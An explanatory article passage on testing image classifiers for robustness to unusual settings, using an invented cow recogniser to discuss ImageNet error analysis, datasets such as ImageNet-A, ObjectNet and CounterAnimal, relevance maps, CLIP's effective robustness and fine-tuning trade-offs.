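| Background error | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer | "sheep" for a cow in a sheep pen | photograph cows in sheep pens |
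| Atypical example | 7.9% | "hamper" for an unusual stove | "dog" for a shaggy Highland calf | collect unusual breeds and coats |

The panel separately judged how severe the 378 errors were. It rated about 40% as major, meaning that anyone who understood the labels would find them obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for some pieces of dough. The share was similar for a second, more accurate network, at 36%.

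Backgrounds caused a small share of the errors here, but they would probably cause more in pictures from a new farm, because ImageNet's test pictures come from the same source as its training pictures. Most pairs of labels were confused only once or twice, so better pictures of a few troublesome classes wouldn't have prevented many of the errors.

Reviewing only the errors biases the score, because it can raise the score but never lower it. If somebody labelled a buffalo "cow" and the recogniser agreed, the picture counts as a success and nobody looks at it again. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed pictures of this kind. The makers of the recogniser can correct for the bias by also checking a random sample of its successes. If two of 100 such pictures had the wrong label, there would be about 12 hidden errors among the 596 pictures it supposedly got right, raising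 its total from the 24 known errors to about 36.

Near misses are usually easy to understand, but background errors can be baffling. For several of the worst, Vasudevan and colleagues found the ten most similar training pictures by comparing the vectors that the network computes for each picture. In one case, the network had answered "dishwasher" for a picture without one, and eight of the ten training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. In another, it had called a hammer a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as was the shovel in all ten training pictures. This check takes a few minutes per error and shows what is missing from the training collection.

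### Collecting odd pictures

The errors found so far can only come from settings that the test contains. The next step is to collect pictures from outside the test, as Shane did informally with sheep indoors and on leashes. Researchers have built three well-known public collections this way. Each uses a different rule for choosing pictures, and that rule determines what a score means.

ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a particular network got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse and downloaded pictures of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran each picture through two versions of ResNet-50 and threw it out if either version got any of ten crops right, or gave the right label a confidence above 15%. From what remained they picked clear pictures by hand, 7,500 in all. (They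 made a companion set, ImageNet-O, from things that aren't on the label list.)

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, though ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes. The best vision transformer described in "Natural Adversarial Examples" got 28%, and the paper estimates that people get about 90%. Many of the failures seem to come from shortcuts. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. They also classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the video frame.

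The 2% doesn't measure the network's accuracy on unfiltered pictures, because the filter kept only pictures the network had failed on. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures, and the filter removed 89% of them because ResNet-50 had done at least passably on them. They put 80 of the remaining 8,925 into the collection.

The filter also distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose two recognisers each get 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and 50 of their errors are on the same pictures. If a developer tests both on only the 100 pictures the first got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally good. Vasudevan's team saw this effect in their set of 68 major errors, which they chose because at least three of four networks had made them. The network with the lowest overall accuracy did best on the set, with 24 right. The team warns that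 later networks may score well on such sets for the same reason.

DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used to choose the pictures, also scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. The low scores therefore came mostly from a weakness that the networks of the time shared, not just from how the pictures were chosen.

### New photographs of household objects

ObjectNet avoids the filter. Its makers paid online workers to photograph objects with a phone app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) explains that the pictures were new, whereas most collections rely on pictures people have already uploaded. ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, and its licence allows testing but not training. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet.

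Researchers have disputed how much of that loss is real since 2020. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) argues that the networks had learned from pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet's photographs are often cluttered. If the expected answer is "teapot", a network that names the table under it gets no credit. An earlier version of the argument, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), called this a major flaw. Borji drew a box around the right object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside the box.

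Cropping helped a great deal. It recovered 10 to 15 points of accuracy compared with the scores that ObjectNet's makers had published, and 20 to 30 points compared with Borji's own scores for whole pictures. Accuracy for bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

The larger figure is the fairer measure of what cropping does, because Borji scored the cropped and whole pictures with the same code. But Borji's scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because the published scores were averages over several altered copies of each picture. Subtracting 20 to 30 points from the published loss would therefore be a mistake. Borji estimates that adding even 25 points to the best published result would leave a gap, and concludes that networks still suffered drastically on ObjectNet.

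Besides removing clutter, cropping makes the object bigger and removes most of the background, so part of the gain may come from taking away a misleading setting, which is what ObjectNet was meant to test. A person drew the boxes, as in Beery's experiment, so the loss on whole pictures is closer to what a farmer would see unless a detector finds the cow first.

For anyone interested in cows, ObjectNet has a more basic limitation. Workers could only photograph things they had at home and could pick up.

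### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

*FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) comes closest to the cow on the beach. Kattakinda and Feizi noticed that a search for "bird" returns birds in trees, but a search for "bird indoors" still finds a few birds indoors. They searched for ten kinds of object, including horses, dogs and deer but not cows, with phrases such as "on water", "in fog" and "at night". Paid workers then recorded the time of day, weather and location in each picture. About 21,000 pictures remained.

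The team marked some combinations as uncommon, such as a ship on grass or any object in the rain, and tested eight networks trained in various ways. Accuracy on pictures with at least one uncommon attribute was lower by 21.6 percentage points for CLIP and 29.8 for ResNet-50, with the others in between. Because every picture has these notes, the team could also separate the causes:

| Network | Loss at night | Loss in bad weather | Loss in an uncommon location |
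|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 points | 23 points | 20 points |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| CLIP | 0 points | 17 points | 15 points |

The scoring probably exaggerates how much accuracy the networks lose because of location. They chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and any label outside the ten kinds of object counted as wrong. A network that answered "seashore" for a horse on a beach would have been marked wrong. Rare combinations of object and setting also have few pictures. FOCUS has 1,142 pictures of horses on grass but only 93 of horses indoors.

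Networks have become much better at two of these three collections. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a vision-language model from Meta that learned from 5.4 billion pictures with text, and later from 22 million videos. Without training specifically on ImageNet's labels, the model scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared categories. Its closest rival, SigLIP2, scored 90.5% and 88.0%. In *IronViT* (September 2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues still found these two model families strongest on average across ImageNet and several harder versions of it.

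| Collection | Rule for choosing pictures | What varies | Early scores | Best score in *Perception Encoder* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 got them wrong | whatever confused ResNet-50 | 2% to 28% | 92.6% |
| ObjectNet | workers followed instructions | background, rotation, viewpoint | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 88.2% |
| FOCUS | a search named the setting | time, weather, location | 22 to 30 points lower in uncommon settings | not tested |

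The best model now does about as well on ImageNet-A as the graduate students who assembled it, but smaller models do much worse. The smallest version of the Meta model, which has about a twentieth as many weights in its image network, scored 78.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 62.4% on ImageNet-A. A company running its recogniser on a cheap barn camera may have to use a network of that size.

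No public collection will have the right cows in it, so the makers of the invented recogniser would need to build a small one. They would do better to search by setting, as was done for FOCUS. They could gather 50 pictures each of cows in snow, on beaches, in lorries and at night, and keep all of them whether or not the recogniser fails. An accuracy of 80% on the snow pictures would then be a rough estimate of the recogniser's accuracy on cows in snow, with a margin of about 11 points either way because there are only 50 pictures. If they kept only the failures, they would have a useful list of things to fix but no measure of how common those failures are.

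### Changing one thing at a time

Collected pictures can show that a classifier gets cows in snow wrong but not why, because snowy pictures also tend to have flat light and cows with thick winter coats. To find the cause, a developer has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Xiao's team did when they swapped backgrounds.

Computer graphics give the most control. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 detailed 3D models of things found on roads and kept the 30 most realistic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. They drew each against a plain background so that scenery wouldn't affect the results. Inception v3 got 83% of the drawings right in ordinary views, slightly better than its 77% on ImageNet photographs, so the drawings were evidently good enough for it to recognize.

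Then they placed the objects at random positions and rotations. For the median object, the network was right 3% of the time. Changing the lighting made little difference. In *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an account for general readers, Kunz (2019) mentions vehicles that the network mistook for a bobsled, a punching bag and a parachute.

The 97% failure rate is a share of all possible poses, including many that are unlikely to appear in photographs. An upside-down bus was as likely to be sampled as an upright one, and some objects were far from the camera. The network's right answers were concentrated among nearby objects, so some of the failures presumably come from small size rather than rotation. Small rotations can also cause errors, which is more worrying for everyday use. Starting from poses that the network classified correctly, the team could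 find errors by turning an object about 10 degrees sideways or tipping it by 8.

Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception v3 also fooled two other networks trained on ImageNet, and three quarters fooled a detector trained on different pictures. Adding odd poses of the 30 objects to the training pictures didn't help much with new objects of the same kinds. All these networks date from the 2010s, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the method still applies well. For example, a developer could rotate a 3D model of a cow to find the angle at which a ceiling camera system starts failing to recognize it.

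A good enough 3D model of a cow is expensive, and generated or edited pictures are a cheaper substitute. Kattakinda and Feizi note that by 2021 researchers had built an image generator with separate controls for an object's colour, texture and background, and 3DB, a tool that tests classifiers on photorealistic simulations. Recent tests more often edit real photographs, as in COOCo in 2025 and Bersch's tests with pasted objects in 2026, which showed that unsuitable scenes still reduce current models' accuracy.

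Such a test gives pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and the pairs need to be counted as pairs. Suppose an image editor turns the meadow into a beach in 200 photographs of cows:

| Invented result | Right on the beach | Wrong on the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the meadow | 150 | 40 |
| Wrong in the meadow | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 77%. Only the 44 cows whose result changed carry information about the difference, and the uncertainty comes from them:

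standard error = √[(40 + 4) − (40 − 4)²/200] / 200 = 0.031

The drop is therefore 18 points, give or take about 6. But the editor may have caused some of it, for example by blurring the cow's legs or leaving a green fringe around her. To find out, the makers can use the same editor to replace the meadow with a different meadow. If that causes a 5-point drop, the beach accounts for about 13 of the 18 points. Someone should also look through the edited pictures, in case the editor "improved" the cow as well as changing the background.

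### Grouping errors automatically

All of this works only if the developer has thought of snow, beaches or ceiling cameras. When there are thousands of errors, a program can search them for groups that nobody has named.

The usual approach starts from the vectors that a network computes for each picture. A clustering program groups test pictures with similar vectors, and the developer looks at the clusters with the most errors. Suppose one cluster in the invented test has 31 pictures and the classifier gets nine of them wrong, an error rate of 29% against 4% overall. The developer might open the pictures and find that all 31 come from infrared cameras at night. Domino, a 2022 method that Vasudevan and colleagues cite, works similarly, using vectors from a model trained on pictures and text.

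When the worst group is picked from many, some of its excess errors may be due to chance, so the classifier's makers should test it on new infrared pictures before they act. Clusters can also be hard to interpret. A person may look at 31 pictures and see nothing they have in common, or see a shared feature that isn't causing the errors.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaces the panel's sorting by hand with a program that tries the mildest explanation first. The program accepts an answer if the object it names is anywhere in the picture, so "barn" counts as right for an ox in front of a barn. Next it looks for near misses, using 161 hand-made groups of similar labels. It then calls an error a background error if the wrong label and a right one often appear together in other pictures, as skis and ski masks do. Any remaining error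 counts as a severe failure. The team ran the program on 962 networks, too many for a panel to sort by hand, and found that as accuracy rises, severe failures decline faster than errors overall.

The program gave the same answer as the human panel for 73% of the errors that it could explain. That sounds reassuring, but the agreement comes mostly from near misses. Their published comparison gives the counts:

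| Kind of error, according to the panel | Number | Program agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss between two labels | 242 | 192 |
| Near miss, right label not on the list | 54 | 20 |
| Atypical example | 30 | 12 |
| Background error | 52 | 7 |

Of the panel's 52 background errors, the program recognised only seven and classed 23 as severe failures. The panel can be wrong too. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 errors that the program and the panel had explained differently, and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32, though they were judging their own program.

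The program looks for backgrounds that suggest an absent object, such as an empty pasture that makes a network predict "ox". Peychev and colleagues deliberately left out the opposite case, where a network fails to recognise an object because its usual background is missing, as with the cow on the beach. A developer worried about shortcuts can best use the program to filter out the near misses, so that people have time to examine the rest.

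### Mapping what drives the answer

A map of the picture, coloured by how much each part contributed to the answer, can show a shortcut even when the answer is right. Several methods produce such maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score for a label and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that produced it. In its simplest form, an input a_i with weight w_i receives the share

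(a_i × w_i) / [(a_1 × w_1) + (a_2 × w_2) + …]

At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and the relevances add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method on classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner.) One classifier, an older type that isn't a neural network, was very good at recognizing horses. Its maps were brightest in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a line of text, and nobody had noticed in years of research using the collection.

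The maps only suggested this, so the researchers tested it. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained further on the same photographs looked much better, since its maps for horses highlighted the horse and rider. But it had also learned a shortcut. The software padded the edges of pictures to make them square for the network, and the network had learned to use this padding, which was usually plain blue sky in pictures of aeroplanes. People had gone through the maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. The team found it only when they used a program to group the maps by similarity, and the aeroplane maps fell into unexpectedly distinct groups. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which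 changed the network's output.

So a person can look at the evidence in a map and miss it. Maps also show where in a picture the network responded, but not what it responded to. One of Kattakinda and Feizi's examples is a cat in water that ResNet-50 classified as a brown bear. The map is bright on the cat's wet brown fur and dark on its head. The network may have responded to the colour, to the wetness or to fur of any kind next to water, and the map would look the same in each case.

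Different methods can also disagree about the same picture because they measure different things. Suppose a recogniser's score for "cow" is 3 × grass + 4 × shape, and a picture has plenty of grass (1.0) and a half-hidden cow (0.2). Relevance propagation divides up the score, giving 3.0 to the grass and 0.8 to the shape, so its map is brightest on the meadow. Sensitivity analysis, an older method, measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. It gives 3 to the grass and 4 to the shape, so its map is brightest on the cow. Both maps are correct, but a developer who saw only the second might conclude that the recogniser was ignoring the grass.

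For these reasons, a map is more useful for choosing what to test than for drawing conclusions. If the maps for the invented recogniser were brightest on the yellow ear tags that most of its training cows wore, the makers could paint the tags out of 100 pictures of cows and add tags to 100 pictures of sheep. If the recogniser's answers didn't change, the tags would matter less than the maps suggested.

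## Deciding whether to start from a large pretrained model

The makers of the invented recogniser could spend years photographing cows in snow, in lorries and on beaches, or they could start from a network already trained on millions of pictures, a few of which probably show cows in such places. Starting from a pretrained model is normal practice, and Beery's team did it in 2018 with a network trained on ImageNet. Models available now have learned from hundreds or thousands of times as many pictures, mostly with captions instead of labels.

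### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them, so nobody had to label the pictures (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 picture-text pairs for each.

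CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N picture-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every text, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N matching pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The batches had 32,768 pairs, so each picture had to match its own text better than 32,767 others.

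Radford's team first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption. A simpler method, predicting only which words occurred, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as fast. Matching images with captions instead of predicting words was another four times as efficient.

To label a picture with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a cow". Adding a label for buffalo would only require another text. CLIP computes the similarity between each text and the picture, multiplies it by a scale learned in training and capped at 100, and turns the results into confidences with softmax. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.29 with the text for cow, 0.25 for sheep, 0.24 for horse and 0.20 for dog. With a scale of 100, "cow" gets a confidence of 0.98, although its similarity is only 0.04 higher than sheep's.

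Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training pictures for the task. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million pictures ResNet-50 was trained on.

Using words as labels introduces other errors. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 cases in which CLIP gave high scores to the wrong pictures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and some from writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust to shortcuts than linear classifiers were, but much less robust to ambiguous names and text. It might therefore mislabel a cow in plain view inside a lorry if the word "sheep" is painted on the lorry's side.

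Most later vision-language models connect a picture network to a large language model and answer questions in words. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of model: those whose language part learns from text alone before developers connect it to a picture network, and those that learn from text and pictures together. Both kinds can learn expectations about animals from text, such as that chickens have two legs.

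### Effective robustness

A pretrained model may do better on unusual pictures simply because it does better on all pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that separates the two. Researchers first test many ordinary classifiers on standard pictures and on shifted ones, meaning pictures from a different source. They fit a curve, β, that gives the accuracy to expect on shifted pictures for each level of ordinary accuracy. Then

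effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures)

Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. If an ImageNet network and a CLIP model both scored 75% on the original test set, they would score about 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, and the 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

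High effective robustness doesn't always help the user. Suppose that conventional cow recognisers follow the invented line β(x) = 1.5x − 0.62. One of them gets 98% right on known farms and 85% on new ones, as the line predicts. A recogniser built on CLIP gets 92% right on known farms and 85% on new ones, which is 9 points above the 76% that the line predicts. The second has more effective robustness, but a farmer on a new farm would get the same accuracy from either.

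Developers can raise effective robustness by making a classifier worse. Random guessing is equally inaccurate on all sets of pictures, so mixing random guesses into a classifier's answers can move it above the line. The 2020 paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy on shifted pictures. A useful method should improve both. Someone choosing a model can mostly go by its accuracy on pictures from new farms. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers studying why one model performs better on shifted pictures than another.

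### Where CLIP's advantage comes from

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five of these differences separately.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | earlier studies that trained on random parts of one collection | none, though accuracy changed |
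| Text during training | captions against labels on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures | little or none |
| Wording of the labels in use | over 100 experiments with different wordings | rose only where accuracy fell |
| Training by matching pairs | several such methods, on ImageNet pictures alone | little or none |
| Source of the pictures | photographs from the website Flickr instead of ImageNet | clear gain |

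To compare captions with labels, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of ImageNet pictures. A CLIP-style model trained on these texts lost about as much accuracy on shifted pictures as an ordinary classifier trained on the labels. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The last row comes from a collection of nearly 15 million captioned photographs. The team started with a network that learned from the photographs alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted collections. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the captions added very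 little.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training pictures are more varied. Their experiments show convincingly that the source of the pictures matters and that the captions themselves hardly do. The evidence for variety is less direct, because Flickr photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, and the team did not vary one property at a time. But variety is the most plausible explanation, and it fits the grid experiments, in which filling more cells helped more than adding pictures to the same cells. If so, captions help mainly because they let developers use varied pictures that nobody has labelled.

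CLIP's robustness to unusual pictures does not seem to come mainly from having trained on pictures much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing from a CLIP training set the pictures that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's pictures do. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than networks of similar accuracy trained on ImageNet.

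### Polar bears on grass

Most of the tests in these studies were designed to be hard for ImageNet networks, so they may miss the shortcuts that CLIP learns from its own training pictures. Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal collection to look for those shortcuts, and described it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They downloaded recent photographs of animals from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and sorted the rest by background. Then they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

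That model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. It recognised 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% in trees. The table shows how some other models did overall. The letter in a ViT's name gives its size (B for base, L for large), and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels.

| Network | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
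| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

Training on five times as many pictures from the same kind of source reduced the drop in accuracy by less than a point. Better filtering and a larger network helped much more. This fits Fang's finding that more pictures alone don't produce robustness.

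The comparison with ImageNet networks is much less convincing. Choosing photographs that one CLIP model gets wrong puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A's filter did to networks resembling ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the collection this way in order to find CLIP's weaknesses. The ImageNet networks had also trained on exactly the labels in the test. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP models have shortcuts of their own, but it can't establish that an ImageNet network would be a safer starting point for a cow recogniser.

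The backgrounds may not explain the whole drop either. One pair compares flamingos in water with flamingos against the sky, where they are usually flying, so their shape and size in the picture change as well. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of CLIP's errors on the collection to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and the gaps for two of the CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed.

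Changing only the background behind an animal can still reduce a large pretrained model's accuracy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% of the same birds on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water.

CLIP's training method doesn't prevent it from relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that if backgrounds are prominent and strongly correlated with certain captions, CLIP learns to match captions to backgrounds. They also trained CLIP models further on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object usually had a particular background colour. When they changed the pairing, CLIP's training method did no better than ordinary training with labels.

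### Five-legged animals and a giraffe without spots

Models that answer in words can name an animal correctly but describe a typical one instead of the one in the picture. In July 2023, a giraffe with no spots was born at a zoo in Tennessee. Shane tested photographs of it on two models with public demonstrations, and wrote on AI Weirdness that neither reliably described the coat as plain. One of them, InstructBLIP, mentioned the rare brown colour only once. When she asked whether the giraffe was striped, spotted or plain, it answered "striped", but when she listed "spotted" first, it answered "spotted". It gave the same range of answers for a giraffe with normal spots, which suggests that the coat had little influence on them. Shane called the test brief and entirely unscientific.

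Vo and colleagues ran a proper test two years later. They used image generators to add a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, checked the results by hand and asked five leading models to count the legs. All five had correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals they were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did similarly badly.

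The team trained a simple classifier on the vectors from the picture networks inside these models, and it got 95% of the leg counts right. This suggests that the picture networks were not the main problem and that the complete models made little use of the information in those vectors. For the invented recogniser, this is a reason to try training a small classifier on the picture network's vectors before asking a chat model about every photograph, though a result about legs may not carry over to labels.

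The animals were one of seven parts of the test, along with altered logos, flags and chessboards. Across all seven, the five models averaged 17% accuracy and the best reached 20%. Removing or changing the backgrounds raised the average to 38%, so the backgrounds had encouraged the usual answers.

Newer models do far better. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a 2026 page of results, gives these scores on the whole test:

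| Model | Score on all seven parts |
|---|---|
| Best of the five models in 2025 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6 |

The page doesn't list animals separately, so results for them may have improved less than for the rest. The pictures have also been public since 2025, and later models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

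A larger gap remains on a test with new pictures. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

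The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for between 22% and 36% of those with a part added. Telling the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy by only 4 points.

These scores may understate the accuracy a customer would get, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Switching it on for four of the open models raised accuracy by about 4 points, but they did not try this with the two commercial ones. Neither test covers the strongest models released since. The gap between people and models has narrowed a great deal on the older test, but the average model was still about 48 points behind people on the newer one.

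A model that counts four legs on a five-legged cow has still recognised the cow, so these tests don't show that a modern model would miss a cow on a beach. They matter more to a farmer who wants software to report what is unusual about an animal, such as a missing ear tag or a leg held off the ground.

Large pretrained models are also weak at naming things precisely. *Seedance creates new movie-making interface* explains that WorldVQA, a benchmark of 3,500 questions about specific things in pictures, counts "dog" as wrong if the question is about a breed. According to ByteDance's *Seed2.1*, Seed2.1 Pro scored 53.0 on the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.3 and GPT-5.5 34.6. A model that recognises cows may therefore not be able to tell a farmer which are Jerseys and which are Guernseys.

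Finished products can misidentify even common animals. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* described an Australian customer whose home cameras use Google's Gemini. The service kept reporting cats as raccoons, which don't live wild in Australia, although the customer had set the location correctly. It also reported kangaroos and wallabies as people, but recognised kangaroos at other times. One person's complaint doesn't show how often the service errs. The article suggests that the training data may not have been international enough. If so, the effect would resemble using prior odds from the United States, where a small animal by the bins at night is quite likely to be a raccoon. With a classifier that chooses from a fixed list, a developer could avoid the raccoon mistake by leaving "raccoon" off the list used in Australia.

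### What fine-tuning can take away

A pretrained model hasn't learned the makers' written rule about calves and bulls, and it may do badly on pictures from a ceiling camera. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on pictures for the task. This usually raises accuracy on pictures like the new training ones, but *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found that it can lower accuracy on shifted pictures, especially with large training steps. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) also found that more fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar pictures and lowered it on shifted ones.

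*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) gives figures for two versions of CLIP that researchers fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted collections |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 before | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| ViT-B/32 after | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| ViT-B/16 before | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| ViT-B/16 after | 80.7% | 52.8% |

The smaller loss can still outweigh the larger gain if enough pictures are unfamiliar. If s is the share of pictures in use that resemble the shifted collections, the two versions of ViT-B/32 do equally well when

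12.5 × (1 − s) = 4.5 × s

which gives s = 0.74. Fine-tuning pays off overall unless about three quarters of the pictures are unfamiliar. But s differs from one customer to the next. If the makers fine-tuned on pasture pictures and sold the recogniser to a farm that keeps its herd indoors, nearly every picture there would be unfamiliar, and the farmer would get only the loss.

Lighter methods can avoid the trade-off. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and uses 16 labelled pictures per class to adjust how CLIP assigns labels. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.2% on ImageNet and from 57.2% to 60.4% on average across four shifted collections.

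This seems to contradict *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which found that effective robustness fell significantly when researchers trained only a new last layer on top of CLIP. Both findings can be true, because effective robustness compares accuracy on shifted pictures with what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. If each extra point on ImageNet normally comes with about one on shifted pictures, a 5.5-point rise on ImageNet should bring about 5.5 points on shifted pictures, but the lighter method gained only 3.2. Its effective robustness would then fall by about 2 points even though its accuracy rose everywhere.

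Another remedy, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, is to average the original and fine-tuned models weight by weight:

final weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

The makers can try several values of α without any further training and choose one on farms they have set aside for such decisions.

Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy in new places. In the wildlife experiments by Morelli's team, ordinary fine-tuning roughly tripled CLIP's score at new locations. The original model was so poor at naming the animals that its score could hardly have fallen. A cow recogniser is probably closer to the ImageNet case, since captioned pictures of cows are common on the internet, but a classifier for cattle breeds seen from above may be closer to the wildlife case.

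### Cost, and a test the model hasn't seen

The makers would be unlikely to train their own CLIP model, since many trained ones are free to download. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that training 28 small CLIP models took about 8,000 hours on A100 data-centre processors, or nearly 300 hours per model.

The bigger expense may be running the model. A camera that takes a picture every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day, and 20 cameras take 172,800. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per picture, a hosted model would cost about $173 a day. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* describes models that match their Western rivals on benchmarks for a fraction of the price. Even a tenth of $173 a day is a lot for a farm, though. With a small network on a computer in the barn, the farmer would pay only for electricity after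 buying the computer. The farmer could also use the small network for most pictures and send only the doubtful ones to a hosted model.

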